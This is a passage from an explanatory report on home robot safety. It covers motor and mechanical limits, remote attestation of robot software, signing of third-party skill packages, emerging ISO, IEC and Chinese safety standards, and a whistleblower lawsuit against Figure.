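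*Motor controllers* are already in every robot, so capping current or speed costs little. Current largely determines how hard a motor can push. But each controller has information only about its own joint. If the shoulder of a 0.6 m arm and the elbow of its 0.3 m forearm both turn at 1 radian per second, the hand can reach 0.9 m/s, and walking adds to that. The caps must therefore be low enough for the worst combination of joint movements. They are easier to apply to the arms than to the legs, which need sudden strength to recover from a stumble.

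*Mechanical limits* include weak motors, clutches that slip and soft covers, which spread an impact over a longer distance. An arm that strikes with 1 joule exerts an average force of 500 newtons if it stops within 2 millimetres, but only 50 newtons if a cover lets it stop over 2 centimetres. Covers help much less in a fall. If the same 2 centimetres had to absorb all 206 joules, the average force would be about 10,000 newtons.

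Feng and colleagues recommend combining checks during operation with hardware safeguards suited to each robot. One inexpensive combination would be a wheeled base, weak arms with soft covers, and caps in the motor controllers that the network cannot change. Such a robot would be slower and weaker than a humanoid and could not climb stairs, but these safeguards would let the maker update the AI as often as it liked. The AI could improve the robot's perception without directly controlling its movements. Preferred Robotics already separates perception from movement in its robot Kachaka, according to Stacker. AI identifies obstacles and walkable areas, while conventional software controls the movement.

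## Remote attestation: proving to an outsider what software a robot runs

A separate safety controller protects a household only as long as nobody changes the controller's software. The owner cannot easily check for changes, because altered firmware can report a false version number. Huang and colleagues found that the firmware on Unitree's Go2 can be altered.

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. This lets someone outside a robot check whether the software that enforces a safety limit is still in place, and withhold a service if it is not, but attestation does not enforce the limit itself.

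### Who does what

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, an informational document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The document is not itself a standard, and it defines roles rather than message formats.

| Role | Task | Who might do it for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
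| Attester | Produces the evidence | The robot |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with a list of approved software and issues a result | Maker, owner's phone or outside body |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | AI supplier's server, insurer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the list of approved software | Maker or certifier |
| Endorser | Vouches for the robot's protected hardware and signing key | Maker of the robot or chip |

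One company can hold several of these roles. If the maker supplies the list, runs the verifier and controls the servers that use the result, outsiders learn only what the maker tells them.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport model", the verifier gives the robot a signed result, which the robot can show to several parties. In the "background-check model", the robot gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A household that has to satisfy an insurer would normally reveal less to the insurer under the passport model, because the insurer does not receive the evidence.

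### Measuring the software at start-up

Secure boot blocks unapproved software, while a measured start-up records all the software that runs, approved or not. A robot can use both. Each file's measurement is its hash, the short fingerprint also used for signed updates.

The robot adds each measurement to a register in a protected chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Programs cannot write a value of their choice into this register. They can only extend it:

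new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here ‖ joins the two values end to end. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement later, because H works in only one direction.

Suppose a robot measures its start-up code (m<sub>1</sub>), its safety controller (m<sub>2</sub>) and the weights of its AI model (m<sub>3</sub>). The register starts at zero and takes three values in turn:

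r<sub>1</sub> = H(0 ‖ m<sub>1</sub>)
r<sub>2</sub> = H(r<sub>1</sub> ‖ m<sub>2</sub>)
r<sub>3</sub> = H(r<sub>2</sub> ‖ m<sub>3</sub>)

Code that nobody can rewrite measures the start-up code before running it. The start-up code then measures the safety controller, and so on. A tampered safety controller is therefore recorded before it runs.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version with two-digit numbers shows the arithmetic. To compute H, write the old value and the measurement side by side as one number and take the remainder after dividing by 97. If the three measurements are 17, 42 and 58, the register takes these values:

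H(00 ‖ 17) = 17 mod 97 = 17
H(17 ‖ 42) = 1742 mod 97 = 93
H(93 ‖ 58) = 9358 mod 97 = 46

If an intruder installs a safety controller with measurement 25, the register goes to 17, 76 and then 92. In the toy version, the intruder could hide the change by also installing AI weights with measurement 12, because 7612 mod 97 is 46 again. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a file that restores the old value would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

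### The random number and the signature

To request evidence, the verifier sends the robot a fresh random number N, called a nonce. The protected chip signs the register together with N, using a private key *a* that never leaves the chip:

s = Sign(*a*, r<sub>3</sub> ‖ N)

The robot returns r<sub>3</sub>, s and a log of the individual measurements. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recomputes the chain from the log, and looks up each measurement in the list of approved software. If an intruder falsifies the log, the recomputed chain will not match the signed value.

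| Situation | Register | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 46 | Current | Pass |
| Approved update to the AI model (58 becomes 61) | 49 | Current | Pass, if 61 is on the list |
| Unapproved safety controller (42 becomes 25) | 92 | Current | Fail, and the log shows which part changed |
| Hijacked robot sends yesterday's evidence | 46 | Yesterday's | Fail |

The maker must revise the list for each approved update. If the maker adds the new measurement late, every robot that promptly installs a security fix will fail. If it never removes the old one, an intruder can reinstall a version with a known flaw and still pass. A common format for publishing such lists was still a draft in early 2026, according to the task force's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

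A hijacked robot could forward the verifier's new random number to a healthy robot of the same model and return that robot's answer as its own. The verifier can prevent this by checking that the signing key belongs to the robot in question, so each robot needs its own key. If a maker built the same key into every unit, as Unitree did for wireless setup, anyone who extracted it from one robot could forge evidence for all of them.

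If a robot has several computers, the verifier also needs evidence from each one. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which one part collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. If nothing measures a motor controller, the evidence does not cover it, and someone could raise its speed cap without changing the attestation result.

### Proving that a safety check ran

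A start-up measurement may be weeks old, and it does not show that the safety controller is still working. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses this with PEARTS, a system that proves that a particular program ran on a small processor and produced a particular output, such as a speed reading.

PEARTS uses Arm TrustZone, a feature that divides a chip into a secure part and an ordinary part. PEARTS assumes that an attacker controls everything in the ordinary part, including the operating system, but cannot reach the secure part or tamper with the hardware.

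A proof begins when the verifier names a program and sends a random number. Code in the secure part hashes the program, monitors access to its memory and peripherals, and lets it run. Other tasks may interrupt, but the secure code records when each interruption starts and ends. Finally it signs a report:

σ = Sign(*a*, H(F) ‖ N ‖ E ‖ T ‖ O)

The verifier accepts the program's output only if the hash and random number are right, the log of attempted interference is empty, and the log of interruptions contains none that lasted too long. Earlier methods allowed no interruptions during a proof, which could have delayed motor control on a robot.

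Joia Neto and colleagues tested PEARTS on a development board with a 110 MHz processor running FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices. Switching between the program and other tasks took at most 119 processor cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds. Eight test programs took 10.6% to 19.8% longer when each ran as the only task, and the delay grew as the researchers added more tasks. Preparing a proof took up to about 0.08 milliseconds, and finishing it took up to about 0.13 milliseconds.

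These delays could be acceptable on a robot. Suppose a controller has 1 millisecond for each cycle and its safety check normally takes 0.2 milliseconds. A 20% delay plus the preparation and finishing time would lengthen the check to about 0.45 milliseconds, leaving more than half the cycle for other work. However, nobody has shown this on a moving robot with PEARTS.

PEARTS records interference but does not block it, so that other urgent tasks can continue. A hijacked operating system could also keep the safety check from running. The verifier would then receive no valid proof, but the arm might already have hit someone. The method is therefore better suited to investigating accidents than to preventing them. The researchers measured its overhead but not its resistance to attack, which they support by reasoning through the likely attack methods.

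### Experiments on robots and vehicles

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) added a TPM to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Before joining the network, the robot had to pass a check of its identity and software, which delayed start-up by 314 milliseconds. A household would hardly notice this, but hashing a large AI model could take longer. An 8-gigabyte model would take 16 seconds at 500 megabytes per second.

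None of the four attacks in the study altered the robot's software, so the experiment measured the overhead of attestation but not its ability to detect tampering. In one attack, an intruder on the network replaced the speed commands sent to the robot. Attestation cannot detect this because the robot's software stays the same, but the researchers detected it from changes in message timing.

The strongest evidence from moving machines comes from *ARTO* (2026), which tested attestation on the autopilots of robotic vehicles during operation. It detected attacks that made a program run its instructions in the wrong order and attacks that changed only the program's data. A speed limit stored in memory is this kind of data. ARTO ran faster than earlier methods, and the work it added stayed within the autopilots' time limits. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already evaluated a related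 prototype on five platforms.

Checking the order in which instructions run works better for a small safety controller than for a neural network, because a network runs much the same instructions whether it commands a gentle movement or a dangerous one.

### Certificates for skills from other companies

Robots may also run software from companies other than their maker. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes motion packages that users can install with one tap from UniStore, Unitree's online store, and reports that there is no accepted standard for signing, attesting or auditing the origin of such packages.

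*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each site keep its own list of trusted publishers. A publisher signs its skill package, and the computer that manages the robots installs it only if the signature is valid and the publisher's key is on the list. This check works without an internet connection. A hospital could accept only publishers that its regulator has cleared, while a household could rely on a vetted store. A site can also require several signatures, for example from the maker, the customer and a regulator.

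The researchers tested the design on a laptop with 1,000 attempts at each of five attacks.

| Attack | Packages refused |
|---|---|
| Unknown publisher | 100% |
| Altered package | 100% |
| Forged signature | 100% |
| Publisher whose key the operator had removed | 100% |
| Old version with a known flaw | 96.6% with a minimum-version setting, 0% without it |

The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, since a key that is not on the list cannot match. They also depend on a strict mode. By default, the program shows a warning but still installs packages from unknown publishers, and the minimum-version setting is off. A household robot would need to block those packages and enforce a minimum version by default.

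The tests do not cover a trusted publisher that signs a dangerous skill. Qin and colleagues repeated the same five attacks with a rule requiring two or three signatures, but they did not simulate one dishonest signer, which is where extra signatures help most. Removing a stolen key also requires a change at every site. An engineer with a few dozen robots can do this, but many households would not.

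*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which covers skills for software agents, points out that a signature shows who signed a package but not how the package behaves. It proposes labels that distinguish unverified skills from those that someone has tested or formally proved correct. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes packages that carry proofs, which the receiving system can recheck without trusting the publisher. Such a proof could show that a robot's cleaning skill never uses the gripper. Proving that the skill never trips a child would be much harder, because that also depends on the room and the child.

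Testing whether software is useful can't replace checking whether it is safe. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) ran a security scanner on 232 skills for software agents and found no relationship between the risk scores and how much the skills helped. The scanner marked eight skills "do not install", but reviews by language models found a real concern in only one, which told the agent to guess passwords and collect private keys. A store that relied on the scanner alone would have blocked the other seven, apparently without good reason.

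### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that attestation identifies software without showing that it is safe. As with signed updates, a dangerous version passes the check once the maker has approved it.

The best reply is to attest a small safety controller that an outside body has tested. The secure part of PEARTS has only 569 lines of code, and inspectors can examine a program that small far more thoroughly than a neural network. The verifier in the worked example could require 17 and 42 but accept any value for the AI model. The maker could then replace the model every week without a new approval. Attestation can thus supply evidence for one condition of the proof by Wan and colleagues, that a new AI leaves the safety check unchanged. It cannot show that the AI has no other route to the motors, so someone still has to inspect the wiring.

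The measurement must also include the settings. If the top speed is stored in a file that the robot does not measure, an intruder can change it without changing the measurement. Arthur and Challener note that TPM registers can record settings as well as programs. A robot could use a separate register for the owner's choices, such as no-go zones, because they differ from home to home.

*Code can change after the measurement.* Like secure boot, a start-up measurement does not detect an intruder who exploits a running program. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. Restarting the robot every night would remove malicious code that exists only in working memory, but the flaw that let it in would remain. Methods such as ARTO can detect some of these attacks as they happen. A safety controller without Bluetooth or internet access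 also gives intruders fewer ways in.

*A cloud model runs outside the robot*, but the supplier's server can attest too, with the robot as the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for power grids and other dangerous equipment, which would accept commands only from systems that pass a check. The supplier could publish a hash of each model version without revealing the weights, and the robot's maker would notice if the supplier replaced the model without telling anyone. This requires suitable hardware on the server and a supplier willing to take part. If a human operator steers the robot, attestation can cover the operator's computer but not the operator's intentions.

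Correct software can receive false information. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can spoof a robot's lidar and make it worse at detecting obstacles. PEARTS protects a sensor reading only from the moment it becomes digital, so the robot could pass every check and still fail to detect a person in front of it.

Attestation can also give the maker more control over the owner. One use that Birkholz and colleagues list is releasing an AI model only to devices that pass a check, partly to stop customers from copying it. A maker could use the same check to cut off a robot that its owner had repaired. The vacuum that Harishankar revived with his own scripts would fail any check against the maker's list. Limiting the mandatory check to the safety controller would leave owners free to change the rest of the robot's software.

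### Choosing the verifier

| Verifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows every version and can send a repair | Judges its own updates and may go out of business |
| Owner, through an app | Wants a safe robot and can keep the results at home | Needs a reliable list from someone else |
| Certifier | Can connect each measurement with test results | Has to keep up with updates and may depend on fees from makers |
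| Insurer | Can reward safe software with lower premiums | May use a failed check to refuse a claim |
| Regulator | Could act on a fault in a whole model line | Would collect data from a very large number of homes |

The maker is technically the easiest choice of verifier but the weakest check on a bad update. It would be better for a certifier to publish the approved measurements of the safety controller, and for an app on the owner's phone to compare them with the evidence the robot sends over the home network. This could continue after the maker closed its servers. The owner could give an insurer a signed result when necessary, although the insurer would want it from a verifier that the owner could not manipulate.

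A regulator has a stronger case for checking machines in public spaces. *Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype delivery drone that can prove to an aviation authority, or to the operator of the airspace it enters, that it started with untampered software. The drone also supplies a log of the applications it has run. Its attestation can detect some deeply hidden malware, but not the most advanced kinds.

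*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that keys and verifiers for drones may be difficult to manage at scale. Those for home robots could be even harder to manage. tokay0 counted roughly 1.5 million Shark vacuums in one region. Checking each of them once a day would take fewer than 20 checks a second, which is not much work for a server. But if 0.1% of the checks failed by mistake, about 1,500 households a day would need help.

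Privacy is another reason to keep routine checks at home. The evidence can reveal that a robot runs vulnerable software, which helps an attacker choose targets, and frequent checks show when the robot is on. Birkholz and colleagues mention a method that lets a device prove it belongs to a large approved group without identifying itself. But an anonymous result would make it harder to contact the owner of a robot that fails.

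### Failed checks and lost connections

Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a device that fails attestation can lose some of its privileges, be taken out of service or be repaired. A hijacked robot may ignore a command to stop, so a remote verifier can reliably withhold only what the robot receives from outside, such as a cloud model's plans. Stopping the motors requires a part inside the robot that the main computer cannot override.

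One such part is a protected watchdog timer, which forces a restart if it does not receive regular evidence that the device is healthy. A restart is fairly harmless on a vacuum cleaner, but it would probably make a standing humanoid fall. It is therefore safer to check a humanoid while it is sitting or lying down, and to let it stand only if it passes.

The response should also depend on which part failed attestation. If the safety controller's software is unknown, the robot should not move under power, except to reach a stable position if it is already standing. If only the AI model is unknown, the robot could keep working within the safety controller's limits while the app warns the owner.

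A missing or late answer is not evidence of tampering. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, separate these cases in a system that lets an emergency vehicle request a green light. A roadside computer grants the request only if its own software passes, the evidence is recent enough and the decision arrives in time:

response margin = D − (t<sub>d</sub> − t<sub>r</sub>)
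freshness margin = F − (t<sub>d</sub> − t<sub>a</sub>)

D is the time until the vehicle arrives, and F is the maximum acceptable age of the evidence. The evidence dates from t<sub>a</sub>, the request from t<sub>r</sub> and the decision from t<sub>d</sub>. Neither margin may be negative. For a vehicle 100 metres away and approaching at 20 m/s, D is 5 seconds, and the researchers set F equal to D. If the evidence is 4.8 seconds old at the time of the request and the decision takes 0.5 seconds, the evidence is 5.3 seconds old by the time of the decision. This exceeds F, so the computer refuses the request even though nobody has tampered with anything.

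Nikou and colleagues tested the system with real security hardware and a simulated vehicle, and it could use the evidence in about three quarters of the situations they examined. Every refusal occurred because the evidence was too old. This is partly due to their choice of F, which means that any decision that arrives too late also relies on evidence that is too old. Even so, the study shows that a maker has to choose the interval between checks to suit the task. If a home robot produces evidence once a week, an intrusion at a random moment will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average.

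Checking more often makes the robot more dependent on its connection. When Gonzales and colleagues disconnected their robot by flooding its Wi-Fi with false messages, it left its planned path. If a home robot stopped whenever it could not reach a verifier, a neighbour with the right equipment could disable it, and it could also stop working if its maker went bankrupt.

Much of the checking can take place inside the robot. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a verifier within a composite device, so a safety controller could check the main computer without a network. The safety controller could also let the robot work for a fixed period after the last successful outside check, then reduce its speed rather than shut it down. If the outside verifier no longer existed, the owner would need a way to renew the robot's permission to operate locally.

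### Availability in consumer robots

It is unclear whether any home robot on sale offers remote attestation to its owner or an outside body. A maker may use it without telling customers, to decide which robots can connect to its servers. Huang and colleagues call for a protected root of trust, which suggests that the Go2 they studied lacked a sound basis for remote attestation.

General security ratings describe a type of robot, so they cannot show an owner whether someone has changed the software on a particular unit. For example, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, scored the defences of three humanoids, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility's Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%.

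Many phones and connected devices already have TrustZone, which provides some of the necessary hardware. However, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes that TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation, so a maker has to add the procedure and protect the keys. For the owner to benefit, the maker also has to publish the approved measurements and let a verifier other than the maker's own server request the evidence.

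## Safety standards and certification for home robots

An approved measurement is useful only if someone competent has tested the software it identifies. For most machines, that test follows a technical standard, a set of requirements that a committee of engineers writes for one kind of product. A certificate is a testing body's statement that a particular product meets the standard. Standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or retailer requires them.

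The main standards for home robots come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its counterpart for electrical equipment (the IEC), and UL, an American safety organisation. None of their published standards fully covers a humanoid robot that walks around a kitchen.

### Which standards cover a humanoid in a kitchen

ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely matches home robots. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers "mobile servant" robots, physical assistants and robots that carry people. A humanoid that fetches and tidies fits best as a mobile servant.

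ISO marked this edition for revision in July 2021. Its members voted on a full draft between August and November 2024, and the final text has been registered for formal approval since 24 July 2025. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), the new edition was still unpublished in September 2026. In the five years since the revision began, Unitree has gone from launching the Go1 robot dog to selling humanoids for less than $5,000.

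ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in homes and businesses. It excludes industrial robots, medical devices, toys, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It also excludes vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, which have their own standards. A humanoid kitchen robot is covered, but a small companion robot could be excluded as a toy.

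The draft also does not cover robots made before it is published. Applied literally, this would exclude every humanoid sold so far, no matter how much its maker later changes the software.

Household appliances have a separate family of standards, and the IEC is drafting an addition for robots, IEC 63682. *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, covers robotic technology in household appliances used indoors. A draft for voting appeared in German and English in June 2026. A humanoid that does housework could come under both this standard and ISO 13482, and its maker would then have to work out which requirements take priority.

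UL 3300 is UL's standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A household humanoid sold in North America could qualify as a service robot under it.

The safety standard most concerned with robots falling does not cover homes. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, including those with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other places. ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and Le Fil Robotique found no announced publication date.

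| Standard | Subject | Latest known status | Would it apply to a walking humanoid in a kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal care robots | Published, awaiting replacement | Yes, as a mobile servant |
| ISO 13482, revision | Service robots | Final draft, unpublished in September 2026 | Yes, if made after publication |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots used indoors | Draft for voting, June 2026 | Probably, once published |
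| UL 3300 | Service, communication and entertainment robots | Published | Probably, in North America |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft, mid-2026 | No |

ISO is also working on *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It excludes service robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it would not fill the gap for a kitchen humanoid.

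The ISO 13482 draft has about five pages on robots that tip over while standing, travelling, carrying loads or colliding with something. But its clause on stability control, the function that keeps a humanoid on its feet, shares one page with three other subjects. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather concluded that no current standard fully addressed the risks of dynamic balance. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) likewise treats humanoids as machines with risks of their own.

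A robot's use determines which standard applies, as Le Fil Robotique points out. The same G1 could come under the industrial standard in a warehouse and the service standard in an apartment. A maker that has certified its humanoid for factories, where trained adults work behind barriers, has therefore not shown that the robot is safe around a toddler.

### From a hazard to a certificate

Certification starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimate how serious each is, and reduce the risk in a fixed order. For most hazards, the ISO 13482 draft puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second, and warnings and instructions last. If a robot's hand could crush a finger, for example, the maker should first consider a weaker motor, then a monitor that limits force, and only then a warning in the manual.

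The draft has engineers decide how reliable a protective device must be by estimating the severity of the injury, the probability of the dangerous event and the possibility of avoiding it. It refers to ISO 13849-1, a general machine standard that grades safety functions from performance level a, the least reliable, to e, the most reliable. Each level has a maximum average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

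These rates are easier to understand for a whole fleet. If 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, together they run for 10,000 × 4 × 365 = 14.6 million hours a year.

| Performance level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failures | Failures a year in this fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1,460 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours | 146 |
| c | 3 in 1 million hours | 44 |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours | 15 |
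| e | 1 in 10 million hours | 1.5 |

If the function that stops a robot's arm fails while nobody is nearby, a self-test may detect the fault before it injures someone.

The required level depends partly on who is in the room. When people are often exposed to a hazard that could seriously injure them, the decision chart in ISO 13849-1 requires level d if they can usually get out of the way and level e if they hardly can. The same slow arm may therefore require level d around a healthy adult but level e around a toddler or someone using a walking frame, who may not be able to step back from it. Level e permits a tenth of the failure rate that level d does.

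Engineers can rarely prove such a rate by running the robot and waiting. If a function works for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the maker would need

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million hours

without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night. Certifiers therefore calculate the rate from data on the parts, the number of duplicate circuits and how quickly the system detects its own faults. The conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues used for comparison comfortably meets level e by such a calculation.

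Software does not wear out as hardware does, so certifiers assess the risk of errors by examining how the programmers specified, reviewed and tested the code. This method works much better for a few hundred lines that stop a motor than for a neural network that keeps a humanoid upright.

The robot also undergoes physical tests, which may measure braking distance, stability with a load and the force of a collision. If it passes, the testing body issues a certificate for that model under a named edition of the standard. The certificate is not reliable evidence about a different design, and new software can turn a robot into a different design without changing any part the buyer can see.

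### When the software changes the next week

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does not appear to include a detailed rule for software updates. Its new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy is about two pages long and has headings for data security, access rights and stable operation. None of the draft's headings mentions software versions or remote updates. However, the introduction says that risk depends on how people program and maintain the robot, and it includes guidance for the robot's full life cycle.

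Other standards set more specific duties. IEC 61508, which the draft lists among its references, requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change to safety software before making it, and to retest whatever the change could affect. The general standard for household appliances, IEC 60335-1, has an annex that deals with unauthorised access and faulty transmissions in appliances that communicate over public networks.

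How much of an old assessment remains valid depends on what the update changes.

| Part that changes | Does the old evidence still hold? |
|---|---|
| App screens or the robot's voice | Normally yes |
| AI model above a separate safety controller | Yes, if the controller's protection never relied on how the AI behaves |
| Walking and braking software | Only after new stopping and stability tests |
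| The safety controller itself | No, except for parts the change cannot affect |

An update can weaken a safety function without touching it. Suppose a separate controller orders a stop whenever a person comes within 0.3 m. The robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop, and it passes the test. The maker then releases a smoother walking program that brakes at only 1 m/s². The robot now needs 0.5 m and reaches the person at

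√(1² − 2 × 1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.63 m/s

A change to the walking software can affect the robot's braking distance even when the safety controller and its software are exactly as the certifier approved them. Remote attestation of the controller alone would not detect this, so the maker has to measure the braking distance again after each such change. The draft includes an example method for this test, which would probably take much less time than a complete assessment.

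Statistical evidence for a learned controller is much harder to renew. If a maker replaced the walking network every month and wanted to show by testing alone that it fails less than once per million hours, it would need 3 million hours of operation without a failure in about 730 hours, the length of a month. That would take roughly 4,100 robots running around the clock for each update. Simulation can provide these hours, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents thick carpets and loose rugs.

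Replacing a robot's cloud AI model causes a further problem. The draft places its requirements on the robot's manufacturer and supplier, and its introduction does not mention the supplier of an AI model. The manufacturer would have to pass those requirements on to the model's supplier by contract.

Strict retesting can also delay security fixes. If Unitree had needed a new certificate before fixing the Bluetooth flaw in the G1 EDU, owners might have waited even longer for the patch. A certifier could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on a set of tests that the maker runs on every urgent patch, with a full review afterwards. Putting the speed limit in a separate safety controller also helps, because if it is in the same program as the AI, every improvement to the AI reopens the safety assessment.

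A certification label on the box gives an owner only weak evidence of safety after the first software update, unless the certifier also publishes the software versions it has approved.

### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism of the ISO revision

Even if a maker retests every version, the tests may measure the wrong things. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues this in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026).

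Lee starts from the fact that people and robots react to each other. A person who sees a humanoid approaching may step aside, freeze or reach out to steady it. That changes what the robot perceives and does next, which in turn changes how the person responds. Safety therefore depends on how the person and the robot behave together, and testing the robot alone cannot establish it.

According to Lee, the revision identifies hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for them. He thinks it covers the hardest problems only as advice or leaves them for later editions. Makers cannot solve the problem by restricting where the robot works, because a home robot has to cope with children, visitors, pets and clutter to be worth buying.

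His criticism is strongest on the question of whose behaviour counts as normal. The ISO 13482 draft takes its figures for how fast people approach machines from an older standard. According to a footnote, users of the standard should consider whether these figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The draft leaves each maker to solve this problem.

Two makers could follow the same clause but reach very different safe distances because they assumed different people. In the 1.1 seconds that the G1 needed to stop in the Siemens factory cell, a walking adult covers nearly 1.8 metres, while a child running at 3 m/s covers 3.3 metres. An older person may approach slowly but be unable to move away.

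Lee wants engineers to check that a robot stays safe across the full range of human conditions it will encounter. He also argues that the working groups do not systematically include the people most affected, particularly older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots. Including them would make it harder to adopt a convenient baseline, such as a healthy engineer in a laboratory, without discussion, though the groups would still need to develop a test.

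Parts of the draft count against a broader version of Lee's criticism. It has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, clauses on autonomous decisions and on making people aware of the robot, and a verification step for each of these hazards. ISO has also published a separate technical report with test methods for the 2014 edition, though it is only guidance. Testers can use these documents to establish whether an arm stops in time, but they are less help in judging whether a nervous person will misread the robot's next movement, which is the type of hazard Lee has in mind.

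The lack of enforcement is a weaker objection, because standards committees cannot fine a maker or withdraw a product. Governments and courts have that power, as do retailers to some extent. European law can give a standard more force, and the draft has an annex linking it to the EU's new Machinery Regulation. IEEE Spectrum printed no reply from the ISO committee.

Prather and Sárosi share part of Lee's concern. Prather argued that standards must guide a humanoid's behaviour as well as its hardware, and called for more research that could inform standards. Sárosi found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

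### China's standard system

China, whose companies make most of the world's humanoids, is writing many standards at once. In early 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry published a standard system for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a body. It is a plan for a whole family of standards, in six parts:

- common foundations
- brain-like and intelligent computing
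- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

The plan does not itself require makers to limit a robot's speed or force. Whether they must do so depends on the individual standards and their legal status. In China, national standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations that can become binding if a regulation or purchasing contract requires them. A buyer who reads that a robot "meets national standards" should therefore check the standard's prefix and subject, since a standard for joint components does not cover how the assembled robot behaves around people.

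The system is meant to cover a robot's whole life cycle, which could help with updates. If each robot had a permanent identity code linked to a register of its hardware and software versions, a regulator could trace every unit with a dangerous version, including second-hand ones, though the code alone could not stop a robot. The register would need a new entry after each update, and the authorities could also see from it which households own a robot with cameras.

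Ethical limits were still under discussion months after the system appeared. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported in July that regulators and industry experts wanted clear boundaries, particularly for robots that offer emotional companionship. Limits on motor force don't prevent the harm a companion robot can do to a lonely person without touching them.

The American industry has argued for a lighter approach. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged policymakers to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding rules, Le Fil Robotique reports. Engineers at robot companies know their machines best, and committees can revise a voluntary standard without waiting for a legislature. But this approach relies on companies acting on what their own safety engineers find.

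### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

A lawsuit against Figure, the developer of the Helix AI system, is about this kind of internal decision. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him that September for raising safety concerns. He has more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, according to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

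He alleges that the Figure 02 robot generated more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull in impact tests (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash into a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch (19 mm), but other reports give a quarter of an inch.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel also accused Figure of dismissing several concerns and proposed risk-reduction measures because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He had prepared a safety roadmap that Figure showed to two potential investors, both of whom then funded the company. According to his complaint, Figure drastically changed the roadmap the same month it closed the investment round, and he warned that this could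 look like fraud.

Gruendel and Figure disagree about why he lost his job. His lawyers say that Figure dismissed him days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), which republishes a CNBC report. He says the company cited a vague change in business direction. Figure rejects his allegations, and a spokesperson told CNBC that he "was terminated due to poor performance", according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any of his claims.

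These are one side's allegations, and a former employee seeking damages has an interest in presenting them forcefully. The test reports and internal messages would be much better evidence, if they become public through the case. The alleged impact force does not show how likely an injury is. Many useful machines can fracture a skull, so a safety assessment would have to establish what prevents the robot from hitting a person that hard and how often that protection fails.

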